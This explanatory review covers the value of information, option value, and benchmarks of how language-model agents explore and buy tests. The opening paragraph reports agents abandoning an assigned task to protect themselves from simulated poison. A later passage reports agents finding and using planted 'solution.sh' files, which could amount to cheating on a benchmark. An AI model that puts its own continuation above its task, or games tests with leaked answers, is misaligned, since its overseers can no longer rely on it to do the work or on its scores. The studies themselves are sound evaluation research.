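In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. With a safe path, seven of the eight models always complied. When the path crossed lethal poison, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but three other models still complied every time. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had only six trials. The agents knew about the poison in advance, so the test is about whether they choose to protect themselves or finish the task, and has little to do with spending resources to get information.

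*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and a fourth colleague, 2026) is closer to the subject because its models use energy to think. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, answer exam questions from a shared supply over 30 rounds. A correct answer earns 200, 500 or 800 units of energy, depending on difficulty. Producing $T$ tokens with a model of $S$ billion parameters uses $0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$ units, so 1,000 tokens take 30 units from a 4-billion-parameter model and 45 from a 9-billion-parameter one.

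When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run. The other two lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average. Charging every model the same rate per token kept all five active, although the two larger ones still wrote the most.

Each round began with a discussion in which every agent recommended an action to every other. This gave the agents information about what the others might do, which mattered because agents that answered the same question split the reward. But the discussion also used tokens. When Hansen and colleagues removed it, the two larger models lasted 27 and 16 rounds, and four of the five agents earned more energy per unit used. Clashes over the same question rose from 13 to 21 per run, partly because more agents stayed active. For most of these agents, the discussion seems to have used more energy than its information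 was worth, although the results varied widely across the five runs. The agents couldn't opt out of the discussion, so the experiment can't show whether they would have noticed this.

Making energy harder to earn did not clearly make the agents more careful. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions on offer, the agents used about 17 fewer units per round on average. About half of that reduction came from choosing a question, and a shorter list is quicker to read. One of the larger models sat out more rounds than before, while the other went from sitting out 14% of rounds to none.

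## Observations that remove an option

An agent can run out of options as well as energy or money. In the battery example, a rover with 8 units had to skip its survey to keep the option of drilling at both sites. The survey would have removed that option by using energy, but some observations remove an option without using any resource.

The proof that free information never lowers the expected payoff assumes that an agent can still do anything after looking that it could have done before. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a set of options $A$ and has only the smaller set $A_o$ left after result $o$. If $V_A(b)$ is the best expected payoff with belief $b$ and options $A$, looking changes the expected payoff by

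$$\underbrace{\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V_A(b_o)-V_A(b)}_{\text{value of the information}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_o \Pr(o)\,\big[V_A(b_o)-V_{A_o}(b_o)\big]}_{\text{value of the lost options}}.$$

Neither part can be negative, so the agent should look only if the information is worth more than the options it loses.

Zhang gives the example of a laboratory test that uses up its only sample. Suppose the rover, which gives site A a probability of 0.6, has one soil sample. It can use the sample for a quick test that is right 80% of the time or for a full analysis that is always right, and neither uses any other resource. Drilling at once has an expected payoff of 6. The quick test raises this to 8 and the full analysis raises it to 10, so running the quick test removes the better option and leaves the expected payoff 2 lower than it could have been.

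### When other people know that you looked

With a read receipt, another of Zhang's examples, the sender learns that someone has opened a message. The reader may still have every option, but the sender may now act differently. This breaks the theorem's assumption that looking does not change the probabilities of the states, because the sender's next move is part of the state the reader faces.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game by Martin Osborne in which such an observation does harm. In one version, someone has tossed a coin out of sight. Ann can share, or she can try to take everything by naming the side that came up. At the same time, Ben decides whether to trust her or protect himself.

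| Ben's payoff, Ann's payoff | Ann shares | Ann names the right side | Ann names the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben trusts Ann | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ben protects himself | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |

If Ann hasn't seen the coin, sharing is her best move whatever Ben does. Ben can therefore trust her, and both get 2. If Ben knows she has seen it, he expects her to name the right side, so he protects himself and she gets 0.3, which is 1.7 less than if she hadn't looked. If she could look without his knowledge, she would get 3, a gain of 1.

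Hirshleifer (1971) found in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that information can also hurt a whole market. Suppose rain will fall on one of two farms, with equal chance. That farm will harvest 90 tonnes of corn and the other 10. If the farmers agree in advance to pool their harvests and split them equally, each is certain of 50. If a public forecast names the lucky farm before they agree, its owner has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 90 or 10. For a farmer whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the harvest, that gamble is worth the same as a certain 30 tonnes, so each would give up as much as 20 of the 50 tonnes to stop the forecast.

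The theorem covers a single decision-maker who is free to ignore what they learn. Each farmer can ignore the forecast but can't make the other ignore it, so they lose the option to insure. Hirshleifer calls this added danger "distributive risk". A farmer who alone saw the forecast could profit by selling claims to corn that won't grow.

The harm depends on when the news arrives and what people can do with it. Hirshleifer notes that a forecast does no such harm once people have made their trades, and that it can help if they can still change what they produce. *The Two Faces of Information* describes the same tension in an economy without insurance contracts, where public information helps people protect themselves but limits how much risk they can trade with each other. Schlee (2001) proves in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* that better information makes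 everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and their combined demand matches that of one imaginary person who owns all the wealth.

Wheeler argues that, contrary to the common view, information can harm people even when they aren't dealing with others. The theorem also assumes that every belief is a single probability, while Wheeler allows a range. Suppose somebody thinks the chance that Germany won yesterday's match is anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. They are also offered a ticket for 40 euros that pays 100 if a fair coin, already tossed, landed heads, which is a good offer. A friend then offers to tell them whether "the coin landed heads" and "Germany won" are either both true or both false. If the friend says they are, the chance of heads becomes the chance that Germany won; otherwise, it becomes the chance that Germany didn't win. Either way, it is now somewhere between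 0.1 and 0.9. A cautious person who buys only when the price is good across the whole range would refuse the ticket after either answer, and so would do better to turn down the friend's offer.

### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Lost options matter most when an agent expects to learn something later. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year introduced the idea of putting a value on keeping an option open. Their examples came from the environment, where a developer cannot restore a forest after clearing it.

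Suppose a forest's owner can clear it now, clear it later or leave it alone. Cleared land earns 10 in each of two periods. The standing forest earns 6 in the first period. In the second, it earns 30 with probability 0.3, perhaps because researchers find a valuable plant there, and otherwise nothing. The owner will learn which outcome occurs before the second period starts.

Clearing now earns 20, while waiting one period earns 22 on average. An owner who waits earns 6 in the first period, then keeps the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clears it otherwise, which earns an average of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 in the second. An owner who ignores the chance to learn would assume that the second period earns only the better of the two averages, which is 10 for clearing against 9 for keeping. That owner would value waiting at 6 + 10 = 16 and prefer to clear now.

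The *option value* is the difference that learning makes to the second period. In the form given by Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D,P)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[D],\mathbb{E}[P])=16-10=6,$$

where $D$ and $P$ are the second-period earnings from developing and preserving. This is the value of perfect information again, but the owner gets it only by leaving the forest standing. Waiting gives up 4 in the first period and gains 6, so it is better by 2.

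Economists who study investment also use the term "option value", but for the gain from being able to postpone a decision. The two option values differ in this example, since being able to postpone raises the owner's best result only from 20 to 22. Fisher argues that they are equal, but the derivation works only if an owner who ignored learning would have kept the forest anyway. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning, given that the forest is preserved (6 here), from the net value of preserving it when learning is possible (2 here).

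If waiting reveals nothing, the option value is zero. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay can also have irreversible effects. Postponing limits on greenhouse gases avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. The chapter cites few estimates of option values in practice, and they vary widely. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn more first reduced the amount they would pay by over 75%.

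Henry claims more generally that somebody who expects more information later should take a more reversible position now. This holds for all-or-nothing choices like the forest, but not always when the owner can clear any fraction of it. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for the claim in the choices of human subjects.

### When reading is the irreversible step

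The owner of the forest keeps an option open to use information later. Sometimes, though, getting the information closes the option. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang tested whether language models notice this. An agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, usually just one thing. Under the "lock" rule, whatever the agent has read stays true, so any change that contradicts it fails. Under the "info" rule, reading doesn't limit what the agent can change. The two prompts differ only in the paragraph that states the rule.

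In one of the 60 small worlds, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head for a parade. The dance happens only if the head went onto the troupe's van on Saturday and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. The chance that somebody loaded the head is 0.3, but the agent can go back and load it. A parade notice names the gate, which is equally likely to be east or west. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall.

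Under the lock rule, the agent should read the notice, leave the photo unread, go back, load the head and send the troupe to the right gate, which always works. If it reads the photo, it has a 0.7 chance of seeing the head still on its stand, and then the agent can no longer load the head. Reading the photo therefore lowers its chance of success from 100% to 30%, so the lost option is worth 0.7. The photo has no value as information, because an agent that hasn't read it can load the head whatever happened the first time.

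In another world, the photo is useful as well as harmful. The task needs framed scrolls and a booked wall, and the agent can fix only one of them. There is a 0.3 chance that the scrolls are already framed and a 0.6 chance that the wall is already booked, so framing the scrolls without looking succeeds 60% of the time. If reading changed nothing, a photo of the scrolls would raise this to 72%, because an agent that saw them already framed could book the wall instead. Under the lock rule, reading the photo also has a 0.7 chance of ruling out the framing, which would have succeeded 60% of the time. This loses 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while the information adds only 0.12, so reading the photo lowers the chance of success by 0.30, to 30%.

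Half the worlds contain a "trap" record like these photos, which the agent should leave unread. In 15 others, the agent needs a record that locks nothing important. In the last 15, the record it needs locks a fact but is still worth reading. An agent therefore can't do well by always reading everything or always reading nothing. In the trap worlds, the best policy under the lock rule succeeds 90% of the time on average, compared with 66% for reading nothing and 40% for reading everything.

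Each model played each world 12 times under each version of the prompt. The results for the 30 trap worlds were:

| Model | Read the trap: info rule | Read the trap: lock rule | Lock rule with one reminder | Lock rule with a reminder on every record | Success under the plain lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 14% | 3% | 82% |
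| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 27% | 6% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 27% | 1% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 71% | 70% | 45% |

Perfect play would have succeeded in 91% of the same games. Under the lock rule, nearly all the trap reads lowered the chance of success, while the needless tests in the partner scenarios wasted only their fee. Only DeepSeek Flash mostly avoided the traps without help.

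The exact rates depend heavily on wording. When Zhang rephrased the lock rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's rate rose from 56% to 77% and Luna's fell from 39% to 25%. Zhang did not have people play the worlds, so there is no human rate for comparison.

#### Knowing the rule without applying it

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the lock rule. They played almost perfectly under the info rule, and at least 97% of their losses under the lock rule came from reading the wrong records rather than from what they did afterwards. When a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku attempted that change 5% of the time and Luna 2%. Sonnet attempted it 39% of the time, but almost always wrote that it would fail, often adding that there was nothing to lose by trying. GPT-4o-mini attempted it 75% of the time and rarely predicted failure, so it may not have understood the rule.

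In the scroll world, Haiku calculated that acting at once would succeed about 60% of the time and that the task would fail if the photo showed unframed scrolls. It read the photo without comparing the two options. In the same world, DeepSeek Flash reasoned that looking could only reduce its chances and left at once. In the replies that Zhang sampled, Haiku and Sonnet mostly described a trap as a way to find out which change to make, which would have been right under the info rule.

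It is unclear why Sonnet did worse than Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. Raising Haiku's reasoning effort to Sonnet's setting made little difference. Sonnet wrote less than half as much per step as Haiku, and models' first replies tended to be shorter when they chose the trap. That fits the idea that the models skipped a calculation they could have done, but Zhang didn't control how much they wrote.

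One reminder added a sentence to the rule: "In other words, reading a record can make some changes impossible." This follows from the rule and doesn't identify any record, yet it cut trap reads by about a third for Luna and by half for Haiku and Sonnet. Putting a similar reminder under every record, including harmless ones, removed most of the remaining trap reads. These three models still read the records they needed in 95–100% of games, so the reminder didn't simply make them read less. Notes with the exact changes each record would lock worked no better, which suggests that the models could figure that out themselves once prompted.

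Zhang tested the repeated reminder only in the trap worlds, so it might also make models avoid a record that locks something but is still worth reading. The experiment also can't separate the effect of repeating the reminder from the effect of placing it next to each choice. Neither reminder helped GPT-4o-mini, and the specific notes made it read the traps slightly more often.

The worlds are also artificial. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted them under Zhang's direction, and fresh copies of the same model checked them. The copies' answers matched the exact solver in all 420 checks, but Zhang had asked them directly which changes each record could block. Agents at work aren't asked that question, and they rarely have a rule that states what looking will do.

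Zhang suggests that a warning might work better in each tool's description than once in an agent's general instructions. This is untested, and Zhang cites a benchmark of tool-using models in which adding notes about side effects to the tools' documentation had no measurable effect.

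## How much agents explore in unfamiliar environments

In Zhang's time-travel worlds, agents learned from the prompt what reading a record would do. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent often has to work out the rules by acting and watching what happens. Without a list of possible results and their probabilities, neither the agent nor an experimenter can usually calculate the value of a trial. Researchers therefore compare agents with each other, with people, or with a minimum standard, such as not repeatedly exploring what they have already explored.

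### A grid with hidden rules

In WildGrid, a grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, an agent has to collect three keys and open a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. Besides moving, it can widen its view for one step (SCAN), reveal hidden squares nearby (MEASURE) or act on the square in front of it (INTERACT). All three actions use energy.

By default, the map shows only two keys. The third has to come from a hidden square or from one of two *rule tiles*, whose behavior the prompt doesn't explain. If the agent's energy is high, a rule tile has a 0.5 chance of turning into a key. If the agent's energy is low, the tile never turns into a key, and it becomes a hazard if it is next to another hazard. An agent that scans too much at the start can therefore use up the energy it needs to make a key, and it can learn how much it needs only by experimenting.

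The game also keeps changing. The agent may misread up to 20% of the squares, and its moves sometimes fail. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50, and the agent's own abilities change every 100. Five models played 50 random maps of each size. The table gives the share of games each model won, with the average number of steps in those wins in brackets:

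| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini scanned and measured far more than the others in its first few steps. Its wins took the fewest steps at every map size, but it never had the most wins. Early sensing may have saved it some steps. However, the step counts cover only games that the model won, and GPT-5 mini won just 17 of the 50 smallest maps. If those were the easy ones, its wins would be short whatever its strategy. Comparing models only on maps that all of them won would be fairer.

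Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, did almost no sensing. It used most of its energy early, interacting with tiles by trial and error, and won one of 150 games.

With 50 games per size, chance can easily move a success rate by 14 points in either direction. GPT-5.2's fall from 48% to 26% is probably real, but the changes in ranking between map sizes, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasize, could be due to chance. Their follow-up tests varied one difficulty at a time and used only five games per setting, so each game changes the result by 20 points. In one test, GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. In another, moderate noise in the observations helped some models. Both results need many more games before anyone should try to explain them.

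In the follow-up tests, GPT-5 mini never used MEASURE when no squares were hidden, but used it an average of 2.6 times per game as the share of hidden squares rose. This is sensible, since measuring is useless when nothing is hidden. The result is also easier to believe because it concerns what the agent did rather than whether it won.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also suggest that some models inferred unstated goals, such as saving steps. The prompt weakens this conclusion because it stated that actions have costs and listed the ones that use energy.

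It is also unclear how well a perfect player would do. The paper describes the games as solvable, but even with high energy, both rule tiles fail a quarter of the time, and the game is then unwinnable unless a hidden square supplies a key. A 50% success rate may therefore be closer to the best possible than it looks.

### Counting wasted moves

Win rates don't show whether an agent lost because it explored badly or because it made poor use of what it found. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two causes using only the agent's path.

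The agent walks around a grid that it can't see. At each square, it learns which directions are open and whether the square contains a task. Some tasks depend on others, and these dependencies form a *task graph* that leads to a single goal. In a version about cooking, for example, the agent has to find pasta and tomato sauce before it can make tomato pasta and then add cheese. In the main version, each task has a random name such as D7UX, so the agent can't infer the order from the names. When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the tasks directly before and after it in the graph, but not where they are. If it finds a task before completing the tasks it depends on, it has to come back later.

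A useful destination is either an unvisited square next to one the agent knows or a known task that is ready to complete. Once the goal is ready, it is the only useful destination. A move is an error if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one.

This test isn't sufficient when there are useful destinations on both sides. The agent could then walk back and forth forever, because every step would bring it closer to one of them. The metric therefore also looks at the stretch of moves since the agent last entered a new square or completed a task, and calculates a *stale score*

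$$S_t=c_t+e_t+n_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts every crossing between the same two neighboring squares beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts every visit to the same square beyond the second. A move that raises the score is an error. Walking into a dead end and back out does not raise the score. But if the agent starts in the middle of a corridor and goes up, back, down and back again, it is in the middle for the third time, so $n_t$ rises to 1 and the last move is an error.

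An error counts against exploration if only unvisited squares are useful destinations, against exploitation if only ready tasks are, and against both if the agent could usefully go to either. Park and colleagues deliberately accept either choice in that last case, because the agent can't know whether a detour through new squares will help. So an agent makes no error if it visits every new square before doing a ready task, or if it always goes straight to the ready task. The metric measures wasted moves, but not whether the agent explored too much or too little.

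Park and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best ones reached the goal every time. On a logarithmic scale, differences in exploration error accounted for 95% of the variation in success between models, while exploitation error accounted for less than 1%. Part of this relationship follows from the test's design, since an agent that keeps retracing its steps finds fewer tasks before reaching a step limit it isn't told about. An agent that finds few tasks also has few chances to make exploitation errors.

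A separate experiment gives better evidence about the cause. After each move, a simple program summarized for the model which squares it had visited, which open squares it had not, and which tasks were ready. All of this information was already in the game record.

| Model | Success | Exploration error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 94.3 |
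| with the summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 92.5 |
| with the summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 66.1 |

The summary contained no new information, so much of these models' poor exploration must have come from failing to keep track of where they had been. The fall in steps is also more convincing than WildGrid's step counts, because the models won many more games with the summary, probably including harder ones, and that alone should have raised the average number of steps.

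Instructions also helped GPT-4.1, which succeeded most often when the prompt told it to prioritise unvisited squares. In the cooking version, meaningful names raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors. Each of these figures comes from a small number of runs on four maps.

Good explorers can also explore differently. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a game, Opus tended to head straight for tasks it knew about, while Gemini kept passing through new squares on the way. When two routes are equally long, Gemini's habit is better because it gains information without taking extra steps.

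### Stopping early and repeating old trials

Some of the early tests of exploration by language models used multi-armed bandits, which are among the simplest unfamiliar environments. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran such tests in 2024 and, according to *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), found that the models of that time tended to explore too little.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, a follow-up by Harris and Slivkins, tests the two skills separately. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation, which means choosing well from the data already collected, but they were often too slow or expensive to use. Tools and summaries helped the other models on problems of medium difficulty. Every model still did worse than a simple linear regression, even on nonlinear problems. The models were more useful for exploration when there were many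 options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest which ones to try. This advantage comes from general knowledge, which doesn't help in a bandit with unlabeled arms.

Fish and colleagues test exploration in three business tasks, each lasting 100 rounds. In the purchasing task, the agent has a budget and a list of deals but doesn't know how effective the products are. Each round, it submits a purchase plan and learns how many workers that plan would support. Its score depends only on the best plan it has submitted, so only a new plan can raise the score, and trying one carries no risk of lowering it.

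The prompt includes an instruction to explore thoroughly, but on the medium and hard versions, o3-mini, an early reasoning model, had a smaller share of new plans among its submissions than o4-mini did. O4-mini in turn had a smaller share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. New plans carried no penalty, so a need to conserve resources can't explain why the older models repeated plans.

However, trying more new plans did not clearly lead to better scores. The models' notes suggest this may be because an agent learns less from many similar plans than from a few very different ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made small adjustments to earlier plans, while Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 99.6 out of 100 on the hard version, swapped many units of one product for many of another.

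The scheduling task shows more directly how much an agent learns from its trials. The agent matches workers to jobs without knowing anyone's preferences, and after each attempt it is told about one or more problems, such as a worker and a job that would both be better off matched to each other. Some models kept proposing schedules that contained a problem already reported to them. On the hard version, how often models did this accounted for 86% of the variation in scores among the eight models. GPT-5 scored 90.5 and GPT-4o scored 3.2.

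#### Long experiments

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents the sole task of discovering hidden rules. One of its three environments is a grid with five letters, each of which changes the agent's score or energy. The letter D, for example, adds 1 point if the agent has at least 10 units of energy. Otherwise, it deducts 2 points and adds 10 units of energy. To discover the second half of this rule, an agent has to step on D when its energy is below 10, which may mean running its supply down first.

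In another environment, the agent enters two short sequences of letters and sees what five hidden rules turn them into. When Luo and colleagues required 50 trials, the five models made 54 to 99 tool calls on average. When the models could stop at any time, they made 18 to 25, so they must have run fewer than half as many trials. Without the requirement, Qwen3 235B's score fell by 6.4 points.

Stopping early did not always lower scores. In a third environment, about the genetics of an alien species, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls from 71 to 12 and scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points both there and on the letter grid when it could choose how long to explore. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the fixed limit having been too tight, but Gemini made fewer tool calls without the limit than with it. Tool calls include taking notes and running calculations, so the counts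 don't show how many trials it ran.

Allowing more steps didn't reliably help. GLM-4.5 scored 7.3 out of 100 on the letter grid with 125 steps and 6.6 with 150, a difference that could be chance. In the genetics task, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest tested. The software discarded the oldest messages once a conversation got too long, so a longer run could lose early results. Clearing the conversation and having the agent reread its notes worked better than simply adding steps.

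Luo and colleagues conclude that task length is the main obstacle, because GLM-4.5's score per rule fell from 34.4 with one hidden rule to 5.6 with five. But 34.4 is low for a single rule with unlimited attempts, so the model also had trouble designing or interpreting a simple experiment. People did better than the models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

### Finding the answer and ignoring it

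An agent can explore enough and still gain nothing from it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by planting complete solutions in three existing collections of tasks. In two of them, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents manage things like email and calendars, the help text listed a command with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

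| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday digital tasks) | over 90% | at most 6% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A that Engländer and colleagues trained further. Both columns are shares of all runs. In the Terminal-Bench runs where the agent saw the file, gpt-oss-120b used it 46% of the time and Command A about 63%. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b read about the command in 98% of runs and used it in 0.5%.

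These solutions would normally be extremely valuable. The formula for the value of information, however, assumes that the agent picks the best action after every result. If it actually takes action $\pi(o)$ after result $o$, the information is worth

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\sum_s b_o(s)\,R(s,\pi(o))\;-\;V(b).$$

If $\pi(o)$ is always the action the agent would have chosen anyway, the two terms are equal and the information has zero value. The agent has wasted any resources it used to get the information. If the agent reacts badly to the result, the value can be negative.

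A rover that switches sites only half the time after a "B" result gets a value of 1 from the survey, half the usual 2. If the survey uses resources worth 1.5, this rover should skip it, but a rover that always follows the result should run it. An agent therefore has to consider its own habits when it decides how much to explore.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of tasks without planted solutions and 55.9% with them. It would have completed about 90% if it had successfully used every solution it saw and completed the other tasks at its usual rate, so it got roughly a quarter of the possible benefit.

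Some agents may have deliberately left the solutions unused. A file labeled as the solution could look like a trap, and using it could look like cheating. Engländer and colleagues counted a solution as used only if one of the agent's commands mentioned it, so an agent that noticed the file and chose not to use it would count as ignoring it. This objection is strongest for AppWorld, where agents almost never used the command even with more reasoning.

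Other results suggest that the agents often carried on with a routine. When gpt-oss-120b could reason for longer, it used 46% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, up from 18%. Giving agents a special tool for editing files raised their success on software repairs but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the tool start editing at once instead of examining their surroundings.

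Agents' use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench also depended on their instructions, and was highest when they were told to investigate every file they discovered. The same prompt also worked best on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, so it is harder to attribute the whole result to reluctance to cheat.

A version of Command A trained on AppWorld completed 44.2% of AppWorld tasks on a single attempt with the solutions planted, compared with 34.5% for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. But given ten attempts per task, the AppWorld version succeeded at least once on 65.8% of tasks and the other version on 69.0%. The AppWorld version also used the planted command less often. The narrower training seems to have taught the model one good routine and made it less likely to try other approaches, although the difference over ten attempts is small.

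### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test in which exploration uses up the same actions as the task. The test consists of new turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo a move, and must work out what these actions do and how to finish each level.

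The score compares the number of actions the agent needed with the number that people needed. If a typical successful person took $h$ actions on a level and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1 and a score of zero if it doesn't finish. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. To limit the bill, testers stop the agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human median.

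This scoring method penalizes unnecessary trials and clumsy play without distinguishing between them. It counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't penalize thinking. It also uses human play as the standard, which may be far from the best possible exploration. The Foundation states that people can solve all the games, but it considered a game for inclusion if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it.

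In March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 99.9% for that model in one of two set-ups, and fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize has since recorded several other scores near 100%, while Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the latest results for the other set-up:

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
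|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The large gap between the columns fits Park and colleagues' result with the summaries. An agent that forgets why it tried something needs more actions to find out again.

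The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company preserved the reasoning and condensed older material, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as a fair way to compare companies' models. The version with memory is more informative about how well an agent can explore, because few people would deploy an agent that forgets its reasoning after every move.

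GPT-6 Astra also cost less to run when it reasoned more. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. At maximum effort, it used more reasoning per move but needed fewer moves, so it used fewer tokens overall. An agent that reasons less to conserve tokens can therefore end up using more of them.

The best models now use fewer actions than most of the people tested, which is the measure that matters when an agent's actions are scarce. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that a model can match people's efficiency without forming the same abstractions or revising the same hypotheses, so these scores don't show that the models learn in the same way as people.

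Smaller models are still far behind. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. In Chu and Huang's partner scenarios, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash bought few needless tests and GPT-5.6 Sol bought none, yet both scored below 10% on these games in ordinary set-ups. Evidently, a model that chooses well among tests with stated prices and probabilities may still be unable to work out what to test when nobody has told it the rules.

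## Medical tests and research experiments with real prices

In medicine and research, an agent also has to work out for itself what to test, and the tests have real prices. A doctor must first think of the possible illnesses, then choose among thousands of tests, some far more expensive than others. Experimenters compare agents on such tasks by how often they are right and how much they spend.

### Published cases as a series of purchases

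*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind, built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published for teaching. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a swollen, bleeding throat that antibiotics have not helped. It can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

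A second language model, the *gatekeeper*, has the full case report and reveals only what the agent asks for. It refuses vague requests, so the agent must name a specific blood test. In early trials, doctors and models often requested findings that the report didn't contain, and they could tell from the reply "not available" that they were on the wrong track. The gatekeeper now invents any missing result so that it fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

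The invented results may still make tests look more reliable than they are, because the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it writes them. In one case, a woman was short of breath and had thickened tissue around her heart and blood vessels. The agent's leading candidate was IgG4-related disease, but a blood test for it came back normal. The agent then moved Erdheim–Chester disease to the top of its list and ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays, which both showed the typical signs. The gatekeeper had invented all three results. Real tests are sometimes unclear or wrong, and the reviewers looked for leaks but did not check whether tests failed as often as they do in a hospital.

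Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up the code in a large US health system's 2023 price list. A visit costs $300 and covers all the questions and physical examinations before the agent next orders a test. A third model grades the diagnosis and accepts small errors that would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged.

### A panel of five doctors

Nori and colleagues also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, in which one language model plays five doctors:

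- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser proposes up to three tests that would best tell them apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks the names of the tests and the consistency of the reasoning.

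After debating, the panel asks a question, orders a test or, once its certainty passes a threshold, gives a diagnosis. In the version with a budget, a separate model call estimates the price of an order, and the panel can cancel tests after seeing the estimate. The roles make the model write down the probabilities, the tests that could change them and the prices. The panel weighs these in debate, and no part of the system calculates a value of information.

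| Who diagnosed | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
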